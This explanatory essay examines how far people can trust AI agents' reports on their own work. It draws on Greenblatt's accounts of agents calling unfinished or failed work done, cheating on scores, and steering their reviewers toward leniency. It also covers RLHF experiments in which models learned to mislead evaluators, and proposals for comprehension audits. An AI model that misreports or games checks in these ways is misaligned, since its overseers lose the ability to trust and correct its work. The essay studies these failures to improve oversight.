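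She could also imitate a debate by giving a second AI the same lease and asking it to argue against the first one's answer. Khan and colleagues' debaters were copies of one model, so the second AI need not be a different product. But she would have to choose which claim it disputes. If she chose the notice period, it would probably quote the correct clause and might never mention the £600 charge. She would have a better chance of finding the charge if she asked it to disprove the summary's final claim, that nothing else in the lease could cost her money.

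## AI agents' reports on their own work

AI agents carry out a task in many steps, such as writing a program, running it and fixing what fails, and then report what they did. A reader may have no source text to check such a report against, unlike a tenant who can check an AI's answer about her lease by reading the lease. The person who set the task can compare the report with the work, but this takes much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

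Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks AI agents' reports on their own work are often misleading. In April 2026, in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, he described agents that oversell their work, play down problems and say they have finished when they haven't. His account rests mainly on his own heavy use of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, two Anthropic models, along with impressions from other users, rather than on an experiment. He often left the agents to work alone for long periods on tasks very difficult or hard to check. He expects people who work closely with an AI on ordinary programming to see these problems less often.

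### Unfinished work reported as finished

In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can do other work while it waits, and to make the program interruptible at various points. The agent added asynchronous versions of most of the functions, but the program kept using the old ones. It added no way to interrupt the program and tested nothing. The existing tests still passed because the code they ran hadn't changed. In its report, the agent called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for backward compatibility.

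That phrase is literally true, but it suggests that the new code was running with the old code as a backup, when the main part of the job was missing. Someone who read the report and saw the tests pass would have had little reason to look further.

Another agent ran a script to set up new computers for development work. The script failed with visible errors, but the agent reported that the task was done. Greenblatt discovered the failure only when he started using the machines.

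Some reports mention a problem but understate it. An agent may describe a gap in its limitations section without making clear that it skipped part of the task. In another project, several agents worked separately to raise a numerical score, and Greenblatt asked a further agent to merge their approaches and describe the differences. One approach had achieved its high score through blatant cheating. The merging agent gave enough detail in its summary for a careful reader to work this out, but didn't call it cheating. Greenblatt wasted time having the agent merge the approaches and tune the result before he realised.

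He writes that he would consider a human colleague who behaved like this "pathologically dishonest". If dishonesty means a pattern of errors that favours the writer, these examples fit, since all of them made the work look better than it was. But he chose the examples, and an agent that undersold its work would have caused him less trouble and been easier to forget. He also says he virtually never saw an agent say it was unsure whether it had done a good job. That is better evidence of a pattern, because an admission of doubt would have stood out, so selective memory explains its absence less easily.

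### Asking whether the work is complete

When Greenblatt asked an agent directly whether it had completed the full instructions, it typically said at once that it had not. After the asynchronous conversion, for example, the agent's answers to his general questions about how the program worked didn't mention the missing parts. When he asked whether it had carried out the conversion, it said no.

The same thing happened with a set of test questions that were supposed to require several steps of reasoning. The first version gave away the answer to one of the steps. When he asked to see some of the data, the agent showed him a tidy sample without comment, but it pointed out the flaw immediately when he asked whether there were any issues.

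The agents left out failures but generally didn't deny them, so a user can learn a lot by asking one short question before relying on the work. This is encouraging compared with the consultancy experiments, in which an adviser defending a wrong answer could deny that there was evidence against it.

Even after giving a truthful answer, the agent didn't finish the work. When Greenblatt told it to remove the old code and convert everything, it again did only part of the job without saying so. He had to ask it to check several times.

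He also tried to automate the question. His software made the agent go through a checklist and didn't let it stop until it wrote a sentence confirming that it had thoroughly completed the task. Sometimes the agent wrote the sentence when it wasn't true. When an AI reviewer pointed out missing work, the agent often made excuses, such as being short of time when there was no time limit. It responded much better when a human user hinted that something was missing. A question may therefore work better when it comes from a person than when it is part of an automated check the agent has to pass.

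The wording of a request may matter too. Greenblatt found that an AI sometimes took a request to look for issues as a hint that there was one. Once it repeatedly asked him where the issue was, although there wasn't any. Asking whether the agent did a particular thing is less suggestive, but the user has to know what to ask about.

A direct question can also reveal only faults that the agent can recognise. An agent that misunderstood the task may sincerely answer that it completed everything. He gives no counts, so "typically" could mean anything from a clear majority of cases to nearly all.

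It's unclear why an agent, when asked, admits a failure that it has just left out of its report. Greenblatt suggests that the model may have known at some level that it hadn't finished. Or the question may have led it to compare the work with the instructions for the first time. To tell these explanations apart, we would need evidence about what happens inside the model.

### AI reviewers of AI work

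A user who doesn't know what to ask could have a second AI examine the work. The AI judges that evaluated medical notes missed most omissions, but they only compared one text with another. A reviewer of an agent's work can also run the program or inspect the data.

In Greenblatt's experience, a separate reviewer gave a reasonable picture of fairly simple cases if he told it to be critical and not to trust existing descriptions of the work. Reviews of harder cases were less reliable. Agents that started their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that made the reviews much more lenient. Reviewers also believed misleading write-ups, occasionally even when he had told them to look for the exact kind of cheating that had occurred. They were much more likely to miss cheating when nobody had told them what kind to look for.

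This last problem limits how much work a reviewer can save. To write good instructions for the reviewer, the user has to anticipate how the agent might cheat, which requires understanding the task. For example, someone building a demonstration of a security flaw may need to simulate parts of the attack while working on the others. Greenblatt found that agents sometimes presented mostly simulated results as full successes. A reviewer is more likely to catch this if the user tells it which parts must be real.

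Greenblatt also noticed that a reviewer's assessment could be a surprisingly poor guide to progress, partly because runs that cheated achieved less but looked better. This matters most when people have several agents attempt a task and keep the result that scores best. Suppose a reviewer gives nine honest attempts 6 out of 10 each and gives one cheating attempt 9. A user who keeps the highest-scoring attempt will get the one that cheated. Greenblatt thinks he saw more cheating when he used methods of this kind.

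Repeated reviews during a project may also make the final review less reliable. He found that later reviewers judged a project's quality somewhat less accurately when agents had used regular reviews to decide what to work on. The agents had presumably learned what satisfies a reviewer, which isn't always what improves the work.

Reviewers were still useful. By his own rough estimate, a combination of instructions and checks that he designed for the specific problem solved about 80 per cent of one aspect of it and about 50 per cent of another. He says the setup depended on human judgement, and it also slowed the work down. With Opus 4.6, a very thorough checklist made the results worse overall because the agent spent so much time on unproductive steps.

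If the reviewer is a copy of the agent, it may misinterpret the task in the same way. A different model might not, but it could still be misled by the agent's report. In either case, it seems sensible to show the reviewer the instructions and the finished work before the report.

### Training that rewards apparent success

Greenblatt suspects that agents learned to write such reports during reinforcement learning. In this training, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the model becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. If the grader can't distinguish a finished job from one that only looks finished, both get the same score. An agent could then score well by skipping the parts where it would visibly fail and not mentioning the omission.

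He calls the result "apparent-success-seeking". He thinks it is mostly a collection of learned habits, not a deliberate plan to deceive. He infers this from the agents' behaviour, since he did not study how Anthropic trained them.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment that tested part of this idea. It studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train chatbots. People first rate a model's answers, and a second program, the reward model, is trained to predict their ratings. The language model then answers many questions, and training makes the kinds of answers that get high predicted ratings more likely. Because people in a hurry approve some wrong answers, a model can earn a high rating with a wrong answer that looks right.

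The researchers trained one small model to answer questions about long passages, taken from the QuALITY dataset, and to argue for its answers. They trained another to write programs. For the QuALITY questions, they tried two reward models, one specific to the task and one based on general preferences between chatbot answers. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests of each program, because people in a pilot study had usually checked programs with only two or three simple tests.

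They then hired 35 experienced readers and ten students who knew Python to judge the models' output from before and after training, without telling them which was which. The readers had the passage and three minutes per question. The students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. The table shows how often the readers and students accepted wrong output on questions the models got wrong both before and after training.

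| | Wrong output accepted before RLHF | Wrong output accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely became more accurate. With the task-specific reward model, readers misjudged the trained model's answers, right and wrong combined, 58.5 per cent of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

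Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves, for example by defending answer A and then concluding B. After training, they were more consistent. The model invented evidence both before and after training, but readers found the later inventions more convincing. One person judging an argument cited its made-up economic statistics as a reason to agree.

The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to follow, so the students had to rely more on tests. One of its programs passed 26.8 per cent of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3 per cent for the program it wrote before training. Yet it passed every test written by the student evaluating it, whereas wrong programs from before training typically failed the first test a student wrote. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they weren't being lazier.

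### Flaws in the RLHF experiment

These results date from 2024 and come from models much weaker than current ones, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. Their cause is also disputed. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the training software had cut the stories off after about 480 tokens, roughly a tenth of their average length. The reward models received no story text at all. GPT-4o rated 86 to 88 per cent of the shortened stories as not containing enough information to settle the question.

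In most cases, then, the model could not have worked out the right answer, and the reward model could not have recognised it. When the critics repeated the training with the original setup, their models gave the same letter (always A or always B) about 98 per cent of the time, which left them almost nothing to learn except how to argue persuasively.

Chandna and colleagues then switched to a newer model, had it reason before answering, and gave both it and the reward model the full story. Training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance. Their repeat of the original setup had shown reward rising while accuracy fell, but they didn't see this with the newer model, even with the cut stories. A model whose arguments become more convincing while its accuracy stays flat could still mislead people, though it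 wouldn't meet a definition that requires accuracy to fall.

Wen's team replied in another version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They said that common training software also shortens texts, and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid this. They had withheld the stories from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long document. These are reasonable conditions to study, but the original paper mentioned neither and presented its setup as standard practice.

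The critics retested only one of the three settings and did not repeat the part with human evaluators. In the programming setting, the software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. It also limited program length, which may have encouraged dense code. Even so, the critics would be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the effect there. They also accept the general idea that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

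The two sets of results are compatible if the effect depends on whether anyone can check the answer. When the model can find the right answer and the grader can recognise it, training can reward correctness rather than persuasiveness. Wen and colleagues also found that models trained on actual correctness became more accurate and misled people far less often. The difficulty of checking would also explain why Greenblatt's agents behaved worst on work that was hard to check. But this support for his explanation is indirect, because neither team studied agents like his, which are much more capable and had other kinds of training.

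### Models released since

Greenblatt gave about a 70 per cent chance that within a year the behaviour would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer one of the main obstacles to getting useful work from AI. He gave about a 45 per cent chance that it would be almost eliminated. These forecasts assume that people give future agents tasks as difficult for them as his were for Opus. He was more confident that agents would stop quitting early than that they would stop overselling. He thought similar behaviour was very likely to persist where experts often disagree and no program can check the result.

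When Greenblatt made his forecast, which runs until April 2027, AI companies were already describing their models more favourably than he did. After reading Anthropic's documents, he had expected Opus 4.5 and 4.6 to behave much better than he found they did. The company introduced Claude Mythos Preview the month he made the forecast, and called it the best-aligned model it had released "by a significant margin" on nearly everything it could measure. Judging only from public documents, Greenblatt guessed that the new model was somewhat better on the problems he had described, but not hugely. This was partly because it still cheated on about 20 per cent of impossible tasks despite clear instructions not to, much like earlier models.

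Both sides could be describing their experience accurately. A company that tests each new model on the same tasks will find fewer failures as the models improve, while users like Greenblatt move on to harder tasks and may keep seeing failures. Both sides also have a stake in the question, since Anthropic sells the models and Greenblatt works on the risks they pose.

People can also accept Greenblatt's examples but disagree about what they show. An agent that skips the difficult part of a job may lack the ability to do it or to notice that it is missing. If so, more capable models should improve without any special effort to make them honest. Greenblatt concedes that he often couldn't tell whether this was the cause. Some users told him that overselling was less of a problem with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

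OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* calls that later model the company's most aligned and says that it communicates transparently. In a test with computer tasks that OpenAI had chosen to provoke misbehaviour, the model caused fewer misaligned outcomes than the other leading models. The test measures what a model does during a task, so a model could do well on it and still describe its work too favourably.

Tests by Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, are more informative about finished work. In October 2026, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements an employee's work would have to meet. Epoch's staff would have rejected every piece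 of work or sent it back for revision.

In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on the abilities of other models and limited the length of their output so tightly that 22 per cent of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models instead of a flaw in its own setup. This was a distortion, though it may have been an honest mistake of a kind that human researchers make. A reader could have caught it by asking why so many answers were missing, but the report already contained an explanation.

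Newer models also fell short. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees, not even the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index of AI capabilities. In the October test, Hong and colleagues had found that models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as programming and data analysis, than at open-ended tasks that involved judgement. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 was asked to design a graphic and made a chart too crowded to communicate effectively, whereas an Epoch designer made a clean, simple one.

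Poor judgement is harder to see in a written report, because every sentence can be accurate while the report leaves out what its reader most needed. Checking each statement against the data would not reveal the omission. To notice it, readers would have to look at the data themselves and form their own view of what mattered, as a doctor might note what a reply must contain before opening the AI's draft.

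Epoch measured the quality of the work, not whether the models disclosed its faults, so these results don't settle Greenblatt's forecast. A fairer test would be to give current agents long tasks with parts they can't complete, then count how often they report those parts as incomplete without being asked.

The remaining faults may also be getting harder to spot. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, writes that Fable 5.2 still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks, but that these weaknesses are no longer simple errors or hallucinations. A reader can catch an invented reference by looking it up, but has no equally simple way to check whether an agent used poor judgement in choosing which result to emphasise.

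### Programmers checking an agent's code

Greenblatt has long experience with agents and noticed many of these problems only after the work was done. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well other people check an agent's work. The study had 36 people who knew at least basic Python complete six tasks with a coding agent, which wrote one function for them in each task. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and ask the agent questions. They had to pass an automatic check before handing the work over, and the researchers told them that this check covered only basic functions.

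There were two rounds of three tasks. In each round, one piece of code was correct, one contained a planted error that made the automatic check fail, and one had a silent defect, meaning the code was wrong but passed the check. For example, one task was to add up a gym member's charges and subtract any refunds. The faulty code ignored refunds, so a member who had paid £50 and got it all back would still have a total of £50. Trying an example like this could reveal the problem, but rerunning the example supplied with the task might not.

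Participants fixed the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed to fix it, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident when they failed as when they succeeded. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.14 when they fixed the defect and 3.49 when they didn't. The 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking nearly a point higher, on average, for the one they fixed. Asking people how thoroughly they checked may reveal more than asking whether they are sure.

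The participants rarely skipped checking altogether. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far they got with each silent defect.

| What participants did | Round one (36 tasks) | Round two (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the automatic check | 33 | 32 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 |
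| Fixed the defect | 10 | 18 |

Many participants reran the supplied example or asked the agent to "check" its code without saying what for. Others ran sensible tests unrelated to the fault. In five tasks, the evidence was on the screen, but the participant didn't realise what it meant. But one participant noticed that the supplied example didn't test a requirement about upper-case and lower-case letters, tested that requirement, and saw the code fail.

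Asking about completeness worked well for Greenblatt, but it might have helped less here. His agents had often left out parts of the job, whereas this code covered every part and had one detail wrong.

### Why people did better in the second round

After the first round, participants saw the ground-truth results for their first three solutions, which may well have helped them. One person who had expected to pass every task learned that one solution had failed, suspected a trap, and checked more thoroughly from then on.

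But everyone received the feedback, so the study had no comparison group for measuring how much people would have improved without it. By the second round, participants had also practised with the software and learned what the tasks were like. The three kinds of task came in the same order in both rounds, so an observant participant could have guessed which one would contain the silent defect. Separating these explanations would have required withholding the feedback from some participants and changing the task order.

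The size of the improvement is uncertain too. With about 36 tasks per round, the rise of 24 percentage points has a simple margin of error of about 22 points either way. The defects also varied greatly in difficulty. Participants fixed the refund error in nine of 12 cases, but only one of 12 people fixed an error that merged gym classes when one began just as another ended. However, the researchers randomised which tasks came in which round, and the improvement remained significant when they adjusted for the task.

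Average confidence barely changed, from 4.17 in the first round to 4.09 in the second. People got better at finding defects, but not noticeably better at sensing when they had missed one.

The study also suggests that a visible failure makes people more alert, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases come from only six people, so two or three unusually weak programmers could account for much of the difference. The counts also add up to 13 defects fixed after a visible failure, while the paper's overall rate implies 14.

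Fading alertness also cannot fully explain the result. Participants fixed 39 per cent of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round. If the failure made them more careful and the effect then wore off, their success rate should have fallen back to about 39 per cent, not to 9 per cent. Something else, probably chance or differences between the participants, must have lowered the figure. Dissanayake and colleagues call the finding suggestive and say it needs a larger study.

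### Programming skill and experience with agents

Better programmers fixed more of the silent defects. The six beginners fixed 17 per cent, the 23 intermediate programmers 39 per cent and the seven advanced programmers 57 per cent. The relationship is only just statistically significant (p = .041), but it makes sense, because people have to understand what the code should do before they can think of a test that would expose a fault.

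People who often gave AI agents long tasks were not detectably more thorough or successful than those who rarely did, though with 36 people, the study could have missed a modest benefit. The result fits the earlier evidence on feedback, since nobody normally tells programmers about the silent defects they have accepted.

The tasks were short, and the researchers had planted the defects. Nothing important depended on the code, and one participant said they would check more carefully if the work were serious. On a real project, people might take more care, but they would also have far more code to check, and usually nobody would have told them how little a passing test proves.

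Some participants accepted code that they could not fully follow. One understood what the program should produce but not entirely how it worked, so they ran the tests and handed it over. Dissanayake and colleagues report that less experienced programmers missed more defects but were not correspondingly less confident. A manager who asks whether the code is ready could therefore get the same assurance whether the programmer found the defect or couldn't have found it.

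## Making people answer for AI-written work

If programmers who miss a fault are as confident as those who fix it, a manager learns little by asking them whether the work is ready, and may learn more by asking them to explain it. One recent proposal would have AI companies stop work that nobody responsible for it can explain. This goes much further than the rules that websites and governments have adopted, most of which rely on people to check AI text before they approve it.

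### Approval without checking

Giving people the final say doesn't ensure that they use it. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, had 71 students at a US university look for failures, such as unsafe product advice, in a shopping chatbot. The students had 12 minutes to search by themselves and 12 minutes with AI tools that suggested tests, flagged possible failures and drafted reports. They could edit the drafts, but they submitted 150 of 160 unchanged.

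This figure alone doesn't show that the students missed anything, because a correct draft needs no editing. But the AI flagged a failure in 275 of 310 tests, while the researchers counted only 51 as successful attacks on the chatbot. Unless the two counts used different standards, many of the flags were false alarms. The students still recorded the same type of failure as the AI in 264 of the 275 cases. One student said that with the AI, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it". The students were in a hurry and had little at stake, so professional auditors might take more care.

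Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, asked Microsoft employees what they considered good and bad practice when a co-worker uses AI on work that reaches them. Of the roughly 990 people who answered, 630 said the sender should at least read and verify the work, and 216 said the sender must also understand it well enough to explain it. Skipping the checking or editing, according to 187 (18.9 per cent), moved that work onto the recipient. One respondent said a co-worker had used AI to summarise a document the respondent had written, then asked them whether the summary was correct.

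The question was open-ended, so more people might have agreed with these points if the researchers had asked about them directly. The answers also come from one company and don't show how often people receive unchecked work.

Adding a note about checking may not help. Fourteen respondents objected to labels asking the reader to verify AI text, because the sender is leaving the reader to do checks the sender skipped. Rust Blog's *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy* (2026) describes contributors to the Rust programming language who gave "git diff --check" as their verification. That command looks for stray spaces and leftover markers from merging files, but can't show whether the code works.

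### Whom a reader can question

TsviBT (2025) argues in *LLM-generated text is not testimony* that it matters who wrote a text, even though two identical texts contain the same information. When a person asserts something, readers assume that the person believes it and has reasons. They can ask the author for an example or where the author is least sure, and they can remember how often the author has been right. They can also trace a claim to its origin and learn, for example, that two people who call someone a liar both heard it from the same acquaintance, so there is only one witness.

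According to TsviBT, someone who posts AI text as their own offers readers none of this. If the text says something surprising that they haven't investigated, they don't know whether it is true. If they have investigated it, they could write something better themselves. If nothing in the text is surprising, there is little reason to post it. The claim that they could write something better is the weakest of these, since people can understand a subject well and still write badly, especially in a second language. TsviBT accepts that the objection weakens the more a person changes the AI's text.

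Plato made a similar complaint about writing itself. In the *Phaedrus*, from the fourth century BC, Socrates tells of an Egyptian king who warns that writing will give people the appearance of wisdom without the reality. Socrates then compares written words to painted figures, which look alive but stay silent when questioned. A reader with questions can only reread the text, and the text needs its author to defend it. Readers of a human text can sometimes find the author, but the person who pasted an AI text may know no more about it than they do.

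One reply is that an AI can now answer questions about a text. It can define a term, give an example or defend a claim, often faster than a human author would. A commenter on the forum LessWrong suggested giving AI models permanent accounts there, so they could endorse or disown texts they had helped write. Readers could then learn how reliable each model was.

This answers Socrates' complaint about silence, but an AI's answers don't show what the person who posted the text believes or has checked. An AI may also invent a plausible defence of a claim instead of reporting where the claim came from, though people do this too. Its answers can still be useful evidence about the work. Greenblatt's agents, for example, usually admitted that a job was unfinished when he asked them directly. But to find out whether anybody understands the work, a manager has to ask a person.

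### Vouching, labels and Article 14

In 2025, LessWrong required authors to vouch for everything in a post written with AI help. They had to leave out anything they hadn't verified or didn't understand, and spend at least a minute per 50 words. They also had to avoid the typical style of an AI assistant. The site's staff say this last condition amounted to a ban on AI writing, which they enforced fairly consistently on new users and very inconsistently on established ones.

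A stricter rule had replaced this one by March 2026. Authors must now put AI-written text in labelled blocks, even if they have edited it, along with any of their own writing that an AI has substantially revised. They don't have to label light edits or facts they found with AI help. Software rejects posts whose unlabelled text looks too much like AI writing.

One author asked whether it would be enough to declare that he stood by a piece as if he had written it himself. A defender of the policy replied, "I basically don't trust people to correctly make this call", and said that even some highly rated users got it wrong. He gave no figures, but the finding that people judge their own comprehension poorly gives some reason to believe him.

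LessWrong therefore changed its test from whether authors understand a text to who wrote it, which software can estimate. An author now has to label an AI draft even if they understand it perfectly, but not a half-understood AI answer they have put into their own words. The EA Forum, a related site, adopted a rule because AI writing is increasingly hard to detect and posts with few ideas waste readers' time. Its rule is softer than LessWrong's. It requires authors to disclose AI use and makes weak posts less visible, but leaves readers to decide what to read.

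Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers AI systems in high-risk uses, such as recruitment. Companies must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand what the systems can and cannot do, notice when they go wrong, and interpret their output correctly. Overseers must also be able to stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a system's output), disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system.

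Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that such rules barely address whether people can realistically do all this each time they make a decision. Article 14 requires companies to make understanding possible, but doesn't require overseers to show that they understand a particular piece of work.

The Act, as passed in 2024, was to apply these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment and to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. Guides that still give the 2026 date may be outdated.

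### How a comprehension audit would work

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose directly testing how well people understand AI's work at the companies that develop the most advanced AI, where AI already writes most of the new code. Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its research and development, meaning that the AI does most of a task while a person, who can do so without understanding the work, supervises and approves the result.

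Independent expert auditors would spend months inside a company, following its projects. They would audit "contributions", such as a finished experiment or a change to how the company trains a model. One contribution might include hundreds of code changes. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results answers for all of it, however much AI did.

The auditors would choose some contributions because they are important or new, or because few people seem to have reviewed them, and others at random. If a share *p* of all contributions would fail an audit, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table shows how many random audits are needed for a given chance of finding a failure.

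| Share of work that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding a failure | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

With 17 audits every three months, the auditors would almost certainly notice if nobody understood 25 per cent of the company's work. If nobody understood 5 per cent of it, they would have only a 58 per cent chance of finding even one case. Random audits are therefore better at revealing a widespread loss of understanding than at catching one dangerous piece of work.

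The auditors prepare without telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice. It lasts up to about 90 minutes and resembles an oral thesis exam. Team members may use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or produce answers. The auditors ask what the work does, why the team designed it that way and how it can fail, and follow up on the answers. How much the team must understand depends on the subject.

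| Level of understanding | What it applies to | What the auditors expect |
|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Design, behaviour of the code, and the process and decisions behind the work | Thorough knowledge |
| Familiarity | Main findings and analysis of results | Good knowledge and reasonable care |
| Limited | The inner workings of AI models and the root causes of their behaviour | No more than the industry generally understands |

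At least one team member must be able to answer questions about each important part of the work, but it doesn't have to be the same person for every part. The auditors then give the team a pass, a conditional pass or a fail. A team can get a conditional pass if a gap in its knowledge concerns a less important part, or if an expert has recently left. One critical gap means the team fails.

Bodkin and colleagues illustrate this with an invented case, which they had an AI draft. A team has built software that tests many versions of a model and automatically sends the best one to other teams. AI agents wrote about 70 per cent of the code, people reviewed every change, and the automatic tests passed. The team leader explains the design well. When an auditor asks what happens if a test run stops early, he says the software leaves that run out of the ranking. The code actually replaces missing scores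 with the median score of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could come first. Nobody in the room knows whether that has happened, and the team fails the audit.

In a second invented case, an engineer got an odd result, reran the test and reported only the second result. She couldn't justify leaving out the first, but her team still passed, with a recommendation to be more rigorous, because she could explain what she had done and what she didn't know. A pass therefore shows that somebody understands the work, which may still be unsound.

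After a conditional pass, a manager must close the gap by a deadline, and the auditors then check again. After a failure, the company must pause all releases that depend on the work, including internal ones, until the team shows that it understands the work. A unit that fails repeatedly, or whose failure affects a critical system, loses its authority to release anything. The company must then withdraw the affected releases and add safeguards. Teams can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in force during the appeal. A team that doesn't hold the meeting in time faces the same restrictions as one that failed.

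The company is not allowed to discipline individuals for a poor audit, partly so that it can't blame employees for systems it gave them no time to understand. Bodkin and colleagues also expect people to check more carefully if they might have to explain their work. They cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and others in which people who felt accountable verified more and showed less automation bias.

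### Fewer comments on longer changes

Nobody has yet tested comprehension audits, but Bodkin and colleagues have data on the problem from 2,135 open-source projects connected with AI. Programmers on these projects propose changes that other people can review and comment on. The study compared early 2024, before coding agents were common, with October 2025 to June 2026.

In early 2024, human reviewers wrote 3.96 comments per 1,000 lines of code. By June 2026, they wrote 1.82 for changes with no detectable AI use and 1.44 for changes with traces of AI use. People still reviewed about 80 per cent of the changes with no detectable AI use. For accounts that submit hundreds of changes a quarter, the share of changes that people reviewed fell from about half to a fifth, although it was 44 per cent in projects that had been active throughout.

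Much of the fall in comments per line comes from longer changes. Judging from the monthly figures, the average reviewed change without detectable AI use grew by roughly two-thirds, from about 370 lines to 600, while comments per change fell by about a quarter, from 1.45 to 1.10. Reviewers may have been less attentive, or the longer changes may have contained more routine code that needed no comment, since the line counts include automatically generated files.

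Comments are also a poor measure of understanding, because a reviewer can study a change carefully and approve it without commenting. Open-source projects may differ from the companies the audits are meant for. The data suggest that reviews are becoming less thorough, but they don't show how often nobody understands the code.

### What the audits would cost

Bodkin and colleagues want to begin with a trial of 22 audits over three months, without binding penalties. They estimate the trial would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's, not counting the time to train the auditors and give them access.

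The audits would probably slow work more outside the meetings than during them. Because auditors could choose any piece of work, employees would have to understand all of it. If AI writes code faster than people can read it, development would slow to the speed at which people can understand the code. Bodkin and colleagues intend the audits to slow development, but they don't estimate how much progress a company would lose.

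A company that slowed down alone could fall behind its competitors. Bodkin and colleagues reply that company leaders also have reason to fear losing their understanding of what they build. That incentive already exists, yet according to the paper, these companies are moving away from human code review. Bodkin and colleagues' other answer, a law that binds all competitors, would deal with the problem better.

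### Rehearsed answers

A team could also study its work just before the audit. The short notice and unpredictable follow-up questions should make this harder, and the ban on punishing individuals gives people less reason to cheat. They still have some reason to, because a failed audit stops the team's release.

The auditors are supposed to judge whether team members understood the work when they approved it. This is difficult weeks later, because people may have studied the work since then or forgotten its details. Records from the time can help, as can questions about situations the team hasn't described. Answering such questions takes a situation model, which is harder to memorise than an explanation. Shen and Tamkin's quiz, which people took without AI, gives some reason to think these questions can expose a lack of understanding.

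The trial might not show whether the audits work. If the auditors found few gaps, the employees might understand their work well, or the auditors might be bad at finding gaps. Bodkin and colleagues concede that their trial couldn't distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could test this by including some people who had only read an AI summary of the work, without telling the auditors. If these people passed as often as the real team, the audit would not be measuring understanding.

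### Testing results instead

A more basic objection is that people don't need to understand work if they can test the results. Bodkin and colleagues don't answer this directly. Their closest argument is that AI review cannot replace human understanding until someone has shown that such review is adequate.

The objection is right when a test covers everything that matters. For example, someone who doesn't know how a compression program works can still check whether it lost any data by restoring the compressed file and comparing it with the original.

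But tests cover only what somebody thought to include, which is how the silent defects got past the automatic check in the experiment with coding agents. Mitchell and colleagues add that nobody can list in advance everything an AI agent might do, and that thorough testing of long tasks costs more than most organisations can afford. People also need to understand the work to know which tests are missing. In the invented case of the model-testing software, a programmer could easily have tested what happened to an unfinished run, but would have had to think of it first.

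Understanding doesn't replace testing either, since people can explain how a program works and still overlook a fault in it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to check whether the person overseeing it catches them. An employer could do this far more often than a 90-minute audit, and could give people who miss the errors a break or more training. But planting errors is a form of surveillance, and managers could use the results to judge employees' performance. Reviewers might also learn to look mainly for the kinds of error their employer plants.
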